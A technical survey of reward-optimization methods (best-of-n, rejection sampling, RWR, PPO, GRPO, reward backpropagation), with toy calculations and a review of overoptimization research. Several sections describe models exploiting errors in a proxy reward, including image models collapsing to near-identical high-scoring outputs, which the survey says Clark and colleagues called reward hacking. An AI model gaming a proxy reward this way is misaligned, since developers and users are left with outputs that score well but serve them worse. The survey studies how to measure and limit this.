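# Rejection sampling and gradient-based reward optimization in language and image models

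## The methods compared and the measures used

Reward optimization means making a generative model's outputs score higher on a numerical measure of quality. Text and image models first learn to imitate a large body of existing material, but their developers usually also want answers that people prefer, programs that run, and pictures that match the caption. Once developers can score each output, they can leave the model unchanged, draw several outputs for every request, and return the best one. They can also train the model on the good outputs, or calculate which change in the model's weights would raise the expected score and make that change in small steps. Developers use all three methods on language models and image generators, sometimes one after another on the same model. The methods differ in how much computation they need, how badly errors in the score distort the result, and how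 they affect the rest of the model's behaviour.

### Models, rewards and drift

For a prompt x, a generative model defines a probability distribution p(y|x) over possible outputs y. The base model, often called the reference model, is the model before any reward optimization, and its distribution is p₀. For example, if a prompt has only three possible outputs, the base model might produce A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1.

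A text model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Given the prompt and everything written so far, it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The sampler draws one, appends it and repeats until it draws a special token that marks the end. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the exact probability of the whole response. The reward usually arrives once, for the whole response. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from his course on post-training, contrasts this with classical reinforcement learning, where an agent can collect reward at every step.

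A diffusion model starts from random noise and turns it into a picture over many small steps. During training, developers add noise to real pictures and the network learns to predict what they added. During generation, the network estimates the noise in the current image, and the sampler removes part of it and often adds a little new noise. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) used 50 of these steps per picture in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. Flow models are a related family that also turns noise into a picture step by step. Many noisy paths can end in the same picture, so nobody can compute a finished picture's exact probability. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by treating denoising as a sequence of decisions, each with a probability they could compute.

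The reward r(x, y) is the number that each method is meant to raise. For open-ended requests it usually comes from a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an output and returns one score. Developers train the reward model on pairs of outputs that people have compared, typically assuming that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function. This formula uses only the difference between scores, so the reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Where a program can check the output, as with a maths answer, a verifier replaces the reward model and returns right or wrong. In both cases the score is a proxy reward, and the true reward is the quality it is meant to measure. In the three-output example, A scores 0, B scores 1 and C scores 2, so the base model's mean reward is 0.5.

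Optimization moves the model away from the base, and the usual measure of that drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ p₀) = Σ p(y|x) · log [p(y|x) / p₀(y|x)], summed over all outputs y

The divergence is in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions agree. A model that always produced C would have a divergence of log 10, or about 2.3 nats, from the base model.

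### The objective and its solution

Maximizing expected reward alone has an awkward optimum. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observed that the best possible model under that objective puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, here C. Better exploration doesn't help, and neither does a better reward. Even if C really is the best output, a model that can only produce C has stopped being much of a generative model. The standard remedy is to charge for drift:

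maximize E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(p ‖ p₀)

The maximizer has a closed form, the base distribution tilted by the exponentiated reward:

p_β(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(β r(x, y)) / Z, where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, a 2026 paper, gives a short proof. It expands the objective for an arbitrary p into (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(p ‖ p_β). The first term does not depend on p, and the second is never positive and is zero only when p equals p_β.

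With β = 1, the three outputs have unnormalized weights of 0.6, 0.3e and 0.1e², which normalize to about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The mean reward is 1.06 and the drift is 0.30 nats, so the penalized objective is 0.77. The base model scores 0.5 on the same objective, and a model that always produces C scores lower than the base model, at 2 − 2.30 = −0.30.

Korbak and colleagues multiply the penalty by β and write the solution with exp(r/β), while Black and colleagues write exp(βr), as above, so in their notation a larger β means a stronger push towards reward. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and says that the fine-tuning literature largely rediscovered it.

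Two outputs with equal reward keep their relative odds under the tilt, and adding a constant to every reward leaves the distribution unchanged because the constant cancels in Z. Korbak and colleagues treat the base model as a prior and the reward as evidence, and use this view to separate the problem of choosing the target distribution from the problem of approximating it. The distinction matters for any comparison of methods because a developer can fail at either.

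### Five ways to raise the reward

**Best-of-n** draws n outputs from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward:

y = argmax r(x, yᵢ) over y₁, …, yₙ drawn from p₀

With n = 2, the result is A only if both draws are A, which has probability 0.36. It is C if at least one draw is C, which has probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. B has the remaining probability of 0.45, and the mean reward rises to 0.83. The model's weights don't change, but the procedure still has an output distribution. Lambert points out in *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of his textbook, that researchers can therefore measure the procedure's KL divergence and compare it with trained models. Best-of-n depends only on the ranking of the rewards. If C scored 200 instead of 2, best-of-2 would return C just as often, whereas the exponential tilt would return C almost every time. Best-of-n also cannot multiply the probability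 of any output by more than n, so a small n keeps it near the base model.

**Filtered fine-tuning** trains the model on those of its own outputs that pass a selection, with the ordinary supervised objective:

maximize Σ log p(y|x) over the kept pairs (x, y)

*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) uses best-of-K selection. It draws K responses per prompt, keeps the top one, fine-tunes on the kept responses, and repeats from the improved model. ReST and expert iteration also repeat sampling, filtering and training. If the network fits its training data perfectly, one round with K = 2 turns the model into the best-of-2 distribution, and a second round turns it into best-of-4, with probabilities of about 0.13, 0.53 and 0.34. Five rounds amount to best-of-32 and put 97% of the probability on C, although no round draws more than two outputs per prompt.

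A developer can instead keep every output whose reward meets a fixed threshold. A threshold of 1 removes A and leaves B and C with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Further rounds don't change these probabilities until the developer raises the threshold.

**Reward-weighted regression (RWR)** keeps every sample but weights it by a rising function of its reward, usually an exponential:

maximize E[exp(β r(x, y)) · log p(y|x)], with y drawn from the current model

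Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, developed reward-weighted regression for simulated robot arms. A perfect fit multiplies each output's old probability by its weight, so one round from the base model with β = 1 gives exactly the tilted distribution of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Each round starts from the previous model and nothing ties it to the original one, so a second round tilts the distribution further, to 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66.

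Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) proved in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* that the repeated procedure ends with all probability on the best actions, provided the learner can represent any distribution. Their proof covers weights that are linear in the reward, and they show that a nonlinear transformation can change which behaviour is optimal. In the example, each output has one fixed score, so C remains the best output under exponential weights. Exponential weights can change which output is best when scores are random, because they give an output with varying scores more weight on average than one with a constant score and the same mean.

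**Policy gradients** estimate the slope of the expected reward itself:

∇E[r] = E[(r(x, y) − b) · ∇ log p(y|x)], with y drawn from the current model

The baseline b leaves the average of this estimate unchanged but can make it much less noisy. Outputs with rewards above the baseline become more likely, and the rest become less likely. Suppose the three-output model has one adjustable score per output, which a softmax turns into probabilities. The exact gradient for each score is p(y) · (r(y) − mean reward), so at the first step it is −0.30 for A and +0.15 for both B and C. C's reward is twice B's, but their gradients are equal because the model seldom produces C. B's gradient turns negative once the mean reward passes 1, and without a penalty training ends with all the probability on C. With the KL penalty in the reward, the same algorithm's target is the tilted distribution.

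Two policy-gradient algorithms, PPO and GRPO, recur in these comparisons. PPO learns a value network, or critic, to supply the baseline. It reuses each batch for several updates and clips the ratio between new and old probabilities to limit the size of each update. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which drops the value network and uses the average reward of a group of outputs for the same prompt as the baseline. For example, if outputs A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, a group of A, A, B and C has an average of 0.75, so each A counts −0.75, B counts 0.25 and C counts 1.25. The usual implementation then divides these values by the group's standard deviation. If every output in a group gets the same reward, the reward contributes no gradient. If C has a 10% probability, 66% of groups of four contain no C, and those groups cannot directly reinforce it.

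*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the gradients of supervised and reinforcement learning, which both consist of ∇ log p times a weight. The three training methods described so far use different weights. A threshold filter uses weights of 0 and 1, RWR uses positive weights, and a policy gradient with a baseline also uses negative ones. The first gradient step of filtered fine-tuning on fresh samples is therefore a policy-gradient step with a reward of 0 or 1 and no baseline. After that step, the samples are no longer on-policy, because they came from an earlier version of the model. Filtered fine-tuning usually works through a whole batch before drawing new outputs, so when an experiment finds a difference between it and PPO, the age of the samples may explain the result as much as the formula does.

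**Reward backpropagation** drops ∇ log p altogether. It writes the output as a function g of the weights θ, the prompt and the random noise ε, and differentiates the reward through that function:

∇r(x, g(θ, x, ε)), taken with respect to θ

Gradient-based reward optimization doesn't work for the three-output prompt, because there is nothing between A and B and so no slope to follow. Text has the same problem because sampling a token is a discrete step. An image, however, can change by a very small amount, and a reward network's score changes with it. Backpropagation then gives a direction for every pixel, while a policy gradient uses only a single score for the same image. Clark and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning discards useful information whenever such gradients exist. Using them requires a differentiable reward and sampler, as well as backpropagation through the denoising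 steps.

For the three-output prompt, with a network that fits perfectly, the procedures give:

| Procedure | A | B | C | Mean reward | KL from base (nats) | Entropy (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Best-of-2, or one filtering round with K = 2 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 1.04 |
| Best-of-4, or two such rounds | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.21 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
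| Fine-tuning on outputs with reward ≥ 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| One RWR round, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 1.09 |
| Policy gradient without a penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.30 | 0 |

### What "rejection sampling" means

"Rejection sampling" has at least three meanings in this literature. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) and *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) use it as another name for best-of-n. Lambert uses it for the whole pipeline of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning, and describes best-of-n as closely related. Korbak and colleagues use it for the simpler procedure of discarding an unacceptable output and drawing again.

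In statistics, rejection sampling is an exact method for drawing from one distribution with the help of another. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, brought that version to language models. The sampler draws y from the base model and accepts it with probability

exp(β(r(x, y) − r_max))

where r_max is the highest reward any output can get. Otherwise it discards y and tries again. With β = 1, it accepts A 14% of the time, B 37% of the time and C always. The accepted outputs follow the tilted distribution exactly, with no training. Overall it accepts 29% of draws, so each accepted output costs about 3.4 draws on average. Best-of-2 costs two draws every time and lands on a different distribution.

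Exact rejection sampling requires the maximum reward, r_max, which nobody knows for a real language model, so Liu and colleagues estimated the acceptance probabilities from 64 sampled responses per prompt. *Q-Probe* (2024) avoids sampling until an output is accepted. It draws k outputs and uses a softmax to choose one with probability proportional to exp(βr). This approximates the tilted distribution for finite k and approaches it as k grows. Liu and colleagues describe the common practice of keeping the top few of N samples as the extreme case of their algorithm, which relies entirely on the reward model and does nothing to stay close to the base model. That is correct in the limit, but when N is small, the limited number of candidates partly restricts how far the selected outputs can move from the base model.

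### Sample efficiency

Comparisons usually count reward queries, each of which is one scoring of one output. Clark and colleagues, for instance, plot an image model's aesthetic score against the number of queries used in training. The computation per query varies. A verifier that compares two numbers needs almost none, while a large reward model needs about as much as any other large model. In reward backpropagation, each query also includes a backward pass, so a method that uses far fewer queries can save proportionally less computing time.

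The methods also differ in how much compute they use for training and for each output. Best-of-16 needs no training but generates and scores 16 candidates for every request. Over 10,000 requests, that is 150,000 more generations than single sampling needs, which takes enough compute for a fair amount of fine-tuning. Dong and colleagues present RAFT partly as a way to avoid this extra compute, since training builds the benefit of best-of-K into the model's weights.

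Query counts don't measure memory use, which also differs between methods. PPO typically holds four models in memory at once (the one in training, the reference, the reward model and the value network), while RAFT can load its models one at a time. GRPO does not need the value network, but Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), notes that developers often run it with many more samples per prompt. A method can therefore do well on one of these measures and poorly on another, and papers tend to report the measure that favors their own method.

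### Overoptimization

Overoptimization means raising the proxy reward past the point where the true reward levels off or starts to fall. Suppose the reward model scores A and B correctly, at 0 and 1, but is wrong about C, whose true reward is −1. The base model's mean true reward is 0.20. Best-of-2 raises it to 0.26, but best-of-4 lowers it to 0.18 and best-of-8 to −0.16. The mean proxy reward rises at every step, from 0.50 to 1.55, so a comparison that reports only the proxy reward cannot detect overoptimization. Gao and colleagues made the true reward measurable by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and training smaller proxy models on its labels.

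How soon true reward starts to fall depends heavily on the reward model and its data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a ceiling on the gain in true reward, which grows roughly as √min{log M, K} for M preference comparisons and a KL budget of K nats. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the law fitted closely for both best-of-n and exponential tilting (R² of 97 to 99%). Ten times as much preference data raises the useful KL budget by only about 2.3 nats. Methods tested against different reward models are therefore hard to compare on this measure.

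The choice of horizontal axis can also determine the result of a comparison. Plotting true reward against KL works well within one method, but Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods. A change to the model that is unrelated to reward increases KL without raising the score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot with little increase in KL. They find that best-of-n and PPO look more alike when plotted against the proxy score.

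### Fidelity to the base model

KL divergence is the standard summary of how far the new model has moved from the base model, but it is easy to read too much into it. Because it averages over the new model's outputs, it rises sharply when the new model produces what the base model almost never produced, but only slightly when the new model drops something common. The threshold filter in the example eliminates A, the base model's most frequent output, yet the divergence is only 0.92 nats. With the two distributions swapped, it would be infinite. Researchers also usually average KL over prompts, which can hide a total collapse on a few of them. For image models, they cannot compute the exact divergence between the distributions of finished images because the likelihoods are intractable.

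Diversity has to be measured separately, because KL measures only how far the model has moved. Entropy, a common measure of diversity, is zero when the output never varies. In the example, it rises from 0.90 nats to 1.04 under best-of-2 and 1.09 under the β = 1 tilt, but falls to zero under unpenalized training. Moderate optimization therefore makes this model's output more varied. Clark and colleagues saw their image models improve at first and later collapse to nearly identical high-scoring pictures, which they called reward hacking. Korbak and colleagues would object to that label, since even a perfect reward produces the same collapse if nothing penalizes it. The distinction matters in practice because a better reward model can fix overoptimization, but lost variety requires a penalty, an earlier stop or a different objective.

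Retained abilities are what the model can still do outside the task that supplied the reward. KL on the training prompts is a poor measure of them, so researchers need separate tests. For problems with checkable answers, they often use pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. Suppose a verifier accepts only C, which the base model answers 10% of the time. The base model's pass@1 is then 10% and its pass@16 is 81%. A model that has learned to answer B every time scores zero for any k.

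## Best-of-n against PPO when the true reward is known

Plotting true reward against the amount of optimization takes many quality judgments, because each point is an average over prompts and neighbouring points differ only slightly. Human ratings are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used their gold reward model in place of human judges when they compared best-of-n with PPO in 2022. Much of the later theory is meant to explain the curves they found.

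### The gold-model experiment

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project for training GPT-3 models to follow instructions. For each pair of responses to a prompt, Gao and colleagues marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 of these comparisons, held back a tenth for validation, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. The base model in the main runs was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, fine-tuned on human demonstrations. They optimized its outputs against each proxy, once with best-of-n and once with PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. They shifted all scores so that the base model's average was zero.

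PPO ran without a KL penalty, except in one set of runs that tested the penalty itself. Best-of-n went up to n = 60,000.

On a single prompt, the gold score can change erratically as n increases. In one example, a 12-million-parameter proxy selected answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The proxy score rose at each step, while the gold score rose, fell and rose again. Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rises smoothly and then falls.

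### Two curves

Gao and colleagues wrote their results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. After trying various formulas, they settled on these for the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

PPO: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods and across reward models. Roughly, a describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and b describes how strongly overoptimization then lowers it.

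Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, a − 2b·d = 0, so the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the distance, a/(2b), as the maximum score.) For PPO, a − b·log d − b = 0, so the gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it equals b·exp(a/b − 1).

The formulas also imply that the true reward declines more slowly after its peak under PPO than under best-of-n. At four times the KL at which its reward peaks, best-of-n has lost its entire gain over the base model. PPO still has 61% of its peak gain at the same multiple of its own peak KL, and loses the rest at about 7.4 times.

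The evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger than for the PPO formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats of KL), and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula predicted the new results well. They made no advance prediction for PPO, although they did check that a fit to the low-KL data extrapolated to higher KL. The PPO formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right close to the base model. The alternatives they tried without this defect fitted or extrapolated worse.

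Larger proxies did better under both methods, and the coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size. For PPO, the same value of the coefficient *a* fitted every size, so larger proxies helped only by lowering *b*, which makes the peak later and higher. With fewer than about 2,000 preference comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over 2,000 comparisons didn't help, but training on 8,000 different comparisons did.

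The size of the model being optimized mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter base model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. At least in this setting, the reward model mostly determines the point where optimization becomes harmful.

Why does the gold score fall at all? The simplest account treats the proxy as the true reward plus independent noise. Picking outputs with high proxy scores then partly picks lucky noise. If the true reward and the noise are both Gaussian, the expected true gain is a fixed share of the proxy gain:

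Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

If the true reward and the noise have equal variances, the true reward rises half as much as the proxy reward. This kind of noise can therefore explain why the true reward improves less than expected, but not why it declines. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. This interpretation of the curves is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately.

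### Why the choice of axis matters

PPO needs far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach the same gold score and to overoptimize. The two methods' curves look more alike when gold score is plotted against proxy score. PPO initially needs a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score, but it then peaks at a higher gold score than best-of-n. This evidence favors PPO for developers who want the best attainable quality and best-of-n for those who want to stay close to the base model.

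The difference on the KL axis comes from what each method spends its KL on. The total divergence splits exactly into two parts:

KL of outputs = KL of their rewards + average KL among outputs with the same reward

Best-of-n, with ties broken at random, doesn't change the relative probabilities of outputs with the same score, so the last term is zero and all of its KL comes from changing the reward. With PPO, the last term can be positive. Suppose that every answer ends with one of two equally common sign-offs, which the reward model ignores. If noisy updates happen to make the model always use the same one, KL rises by log 2, or 0.69 nats, and neither score changes. Four independent changes of this kind would add 2.8 nats, which is more than the total KL of best-of-16.

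The methods also accumulate KL at different rates. Best-of-n always samples from the base model, and its KL grows roughly with log n. Each PPO update starts from the previous model, and Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Because of these differences, they warn against comparing methods by KL.

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to use KL as inefficiently as PPO does. The exponential tilt has the highest expected proxy reward of any distribution with the same KL, so an algorithm that reached it would score at least as well as best-of-n on the proxy at that KL. Without a KL penalty, nothing in PPO's objective favors keeping KL low.

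Adding the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL, as expected, but did not measurably improve the gold score. Training settled at a lower KL, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits how far each update moves from a recent version of the model, and they could not explain why that limit seemed to produce less overoptimization than the explicit penalty.

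According to the PPO formula, retraining the reward model during optimization should also increase the gold reward. If developers divide the same total distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the predicted gain is b·d·log k. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every stage and that the stage distances sum to d. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction but did not test it.

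The experiment covers one family of models, one set of prompts and mostly default PPO settings. The gold and proxy models also share an architecture and probably some of their errors, so a proxy trained on real human preferences could go wrong sooner. The gold model's labels contained no noise, while human annotators often disagree.

### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Gao and colleagues did not measure KL for best-of-n. They calculated it with a formula that was already standard:

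KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000.

The KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model follows from ranking all possible outputs by reward. An output's position in this ranking, u, runs from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For a single draw from the base model, u is uniformly distributed. For the highest of n draws, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density. The average of log u under the same density is −1/n, which gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n.

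The derivation assumes that every output has a negligible probability, so that the same output never turns up twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound. In the three-output example, A has probability 0.6 and covers positions 0 to 0.6, B covers 0.6 to 0.9, and C covers the rest. Best-of-2 makes position 0.99 more likely than position 0.91, and the formula includes this difference in the divergence even though both positions are the same output, C. The true divergence is 0.12 nats, while the formula gives 0.19.

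Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this reasoning into a more general proof. It uses the data processing inequality, which here means that merging several positions into one output cannot increase KL. The proof also covers infinite sets of outputs and different outputs with the same reward.

The formula's error can become very large. With n = 1,000, best-of-n returns C practically every time in the three-output example, so its divergence is log 10, or 2.3 nats, which is its maximum. The formula gives 5.9 nats, and its value keeps growing with n. A verifier also caps the divergence. If 10% of the base model's answers to a prompt pass, best-of-n can move at most 2.3 nats on that prompt, however many different correct answers there are.

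For long, open-ended answers, the formula is usually accurate. Beirami and colleagues show that the gap is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely output. This bound is tiny when n is moderate and no single answer is common. For questions with one obvious short answer, such as the capital of France, they found that the formula was already loose at n ≈ 20 with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. They also propose an estimator that needs only the base model's probability for the selected output.

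With the correction, best-of-n's advantage over PPO at a given KL is at least as large as Gao and colleagues reported, because best-of-n drifted no further than their horizontal axis indicates. Researchers who plot win rate against KL also find best-of-n hard to beat, which is partly why some now train models to imitate it.

### A ceiling on the gain

Both of the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted are built around the square root of KL, and there is a general reason for this. Mroueh shows that if the reward of the base model's outputs has tails no heavier than a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, then no method can gain more than

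σ · √(2·KL)

The proof is short. A standard inequality says that for any t > 0,

t · gain ≤ KL + log E[exp(t(r − mean))], with the expectation over the base model's outputs

For such tails, the last term is at most t²σ²/2, so dividing by t gives gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2·KL)/σ, where it equals σ√(2·KL).

For best-of-16, with a KL of 1.84 nats, the ceiling is about 1.92σ. If rewards are Gaussian, the expected maximum of 16 draws is about 1.77σ, or 92% of the ceiling. The share is 91% for best-of-4 and 94% for best-of-1,000. Exponential tilting reaches the ceiling in the Gaussian case because it moves the bell curve upwards without changing its width. So when rewards are Gaussian, a more sophisticated algorithm can achieve only slightly more reward than best-of-n at the same KL.

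Another method, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat, draws outputs until one passes a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold admits the top sixteenth of a Gaussian reward distribution, so that the method also needs 16 draws on average. Its mean gain is 1.97σ, more than best-of-16 achieves, but its KL is log 16, or 2.77 nats, and its gain is only 84% of the ceiling at that KL. Beirami and colleagues also find that, in general, rewind-and-repeat gives more reward than best-of-n for the same compute but less for the same KL.

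If the gold reward has Gaussian-like tails, its gain can rise at most in proportion to d. The PPO formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it must exceed this ceiling close to the base model. With heavier tails, Mroueh's bound has an additional term proportional to KL, so it allows larger gains when the base model occasionally produces exceptional outputs.

A ceiling on the gain doesn't explain why the true reward eventually falls, so Mroueh also assumes that the proxy overestimates the true reward by an amount that grows at least in proportion to KL. The limit on true reward then has roughly the form d(a − b·d). He derives this form for reinforcement learning, but Gao and colleagues fitted it to best-of-n and found a slower decline for PPO. The theory therefore explains the square root much better than it explains the difference between best-of-n and PPO.

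### How much drift the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule in their fits for the effect of the amount of preference data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues gave one, the √min{log M, K} law, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats.

The K in this formula comes from the square-root ceiling, and the log M from a counting argument. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gives an average reward. Even with perfect knowledge of the 2M responses, a developer could do no better than choose the best of them, and the best of 2M Gaussian rewards lies at most about σ√(2·log 2M) above the mean. (The full theorem replaces 2M with the smaller number of those responses that are relevant to a given prompt.)

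Aouad and colleagues also show that the limit is nearly attainable. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses uses the M comparisons and gives the complete ranking of those responses. Because log √M is half of log M, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit when budgets are large.

Preference data therefore has steeply diminishing returns. The experiments ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and that 500-fold increase multiplies √log M by only 1.4.

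For the tests, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the training responses, and the gold model labelled them. Aouad and colleagues then drew 8,192 responses for each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward reached with each proxy as they varied n. The predicted curve fitted well even though the gold rewards they examined for individual prompts were visibly skewed rather than Gaussian. It also fitted well when about a third of the labels contradicted the gold ranking, although R² fell to between 95 and 96%.

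The evidence for the exact shape is weaker than it appears from those figures. For the smallest proxies, with 0.6 billion parameters, √log M and log M fit almost equally well, with R² values of 99.2% and 99.0% respectively when the labels have no noise. The tests clearly favor the square root only with the larger proxies and noise-free labels.

Best-of-n and exponential tilting gave nearly the same results, but this doesn't settle how best-of-n compares with reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues calculated the tilted distribution by reweighting the same 8,192 responses, without training a model, so their result describes the ideal solution to the KL-penalized objective. Much of PPO's KL divergence can come from changes unrelated to reward, so a KL budget derived from this law is not a reliable stopping point for a PPO run.

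Their theory also differs from the gold-model curves in that the true reward can level off without falling. Their proxy gives each response its expected true reward given the data, so a response that nobody has compared gets an average score. However strongly a developer optimizes this proxy, they should not expect the true reward to fall. Real reward models may give very high scores to responses unlike anything in their training data, and best-of-n with a large n will select those responses.

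### Making best-of-n safer

The obvious remedy is a moderate n, but finding the best value requires some measurement of true reward, and that value changes with the reward model. Several proposed methods change the selection rule instead.

Soft best-of-n uses Q-Probe's sampling rule, which picks one of n outputs with probability proportional to exp(r/λ), so a smaller λ favors high rewards more strongly. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) proved that the distribution of the selected output approaches the exponential tilt at a rate of 1/n. For rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence from the tilt is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. With λ = 1, three samples guarantee a divergence below 0.1 nats. Stronger optimization still requires many samples, with the same guarantee taking about 55,000 at λ = 0.1.

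Their three-output example also qualifies the claim that best-of-n is nearly optimal. The outputs have probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Plain best-of-n uses only the ranking, so it increases KL by replacing the worst output with the middle one, which is hardly better. Its reward stays clearly below the best attainable at the same KL until n reaches about 50. Soft best-of-n uses the size of the rewards and comes close to the optimum much sooner.

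Softening also limits how far best-of-n drifts from the reference model. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) derived an upper bound on the KL divergence of soft best-of-n from that model. The bound approaches R/λ nats as n grows, where R is the highest possible reward. The KL divergence of plain best-of-n has no such limit in general.

They tested plain and softened best-of-n with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on safety prompts, using another language model to judge true quality. With a weak reward model, plain best-of-n got worse at large n, and softening reduced the decline. According to their theory, softening doesn't help when the reward model is accurate, because random selection then only lowers the reward.

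Regularized best-of-n subtracts a penalty from each candidate's score before choosing one. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) compared several penalties using three sets of prompts, five proxy reward models and a separate gold reward model. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model generated 128 responses per prompt. In an earlier experiment by Dubois and colleagues, plain best-of-n had already deteriorated beyond n = 16 with 25% label noise, about the level of disagreement in real annotations.

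The gains were mostly small. One penalty lowers the score of candidates whose meaning is far from that of the others. Best-of-n with this penalty won between 49% and 62% of comparisons with plain best-of-n, and was within three points of an even split in 13 of the 15 settings. The 62% came from a setting where the proxy barely correlated with the gold model (a rank correlation of 0.09), and even a randomly chosen response beat plain best-of-n slightly more often than it lost. A much simpler penalty on short answers did about as well in most settings, with win rates of 50% to 55%.

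Penalizing candidates with low probability under the base model never beat plain best-of-n, and with two of the proxies it won as few as 14% to 26% of comparisons on two of the prompt sets. A version that sampled from the penalized distribution usually did worse than choosing a response at random. The KL penalty is the standard remedy in reinforcement learning, but here the candidates already come from the base model, so weighting them by its probabilities counts those probabilities twice. Ichihara and colleagues also note that the base model assigns higher probabilities to short answers, which need not be better. Soft best-of-n has the same KL-penalized target but omits the second weighting.

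In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) asked what any selection rule could achieve with an imperfect reward model. They measured the model's quality by ε², its mean squared error on the base model's outputs. ε² can be small even when the reward model has a serious fault. Suppose the reward model is perfect except on one output in 1,000, which is worthless (true reward 0) but gets the highest proxy score, 1. Then ε² is only 0.001, but best-of-10 returns the worthless output 1% of the time, and best-of-1,000 returns it 63% of the time.

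Their other quantity, coverage (C), measures how many times more likely an ideal model is than the base model to produce a given output, averaged over the ideal model's outputs. A large C means the base model seldom produces the good answers. Huang and colleagues prove that every selection rule falls short of the ideal model by at least ¼√(C·ε²) on some problems. Best-of-n can match the best possible guarantee only if n is well chosen and the likelihood ratio between the two models is small for every output, not just on average. Beyond a critical n, best-of-n provably gets worse.

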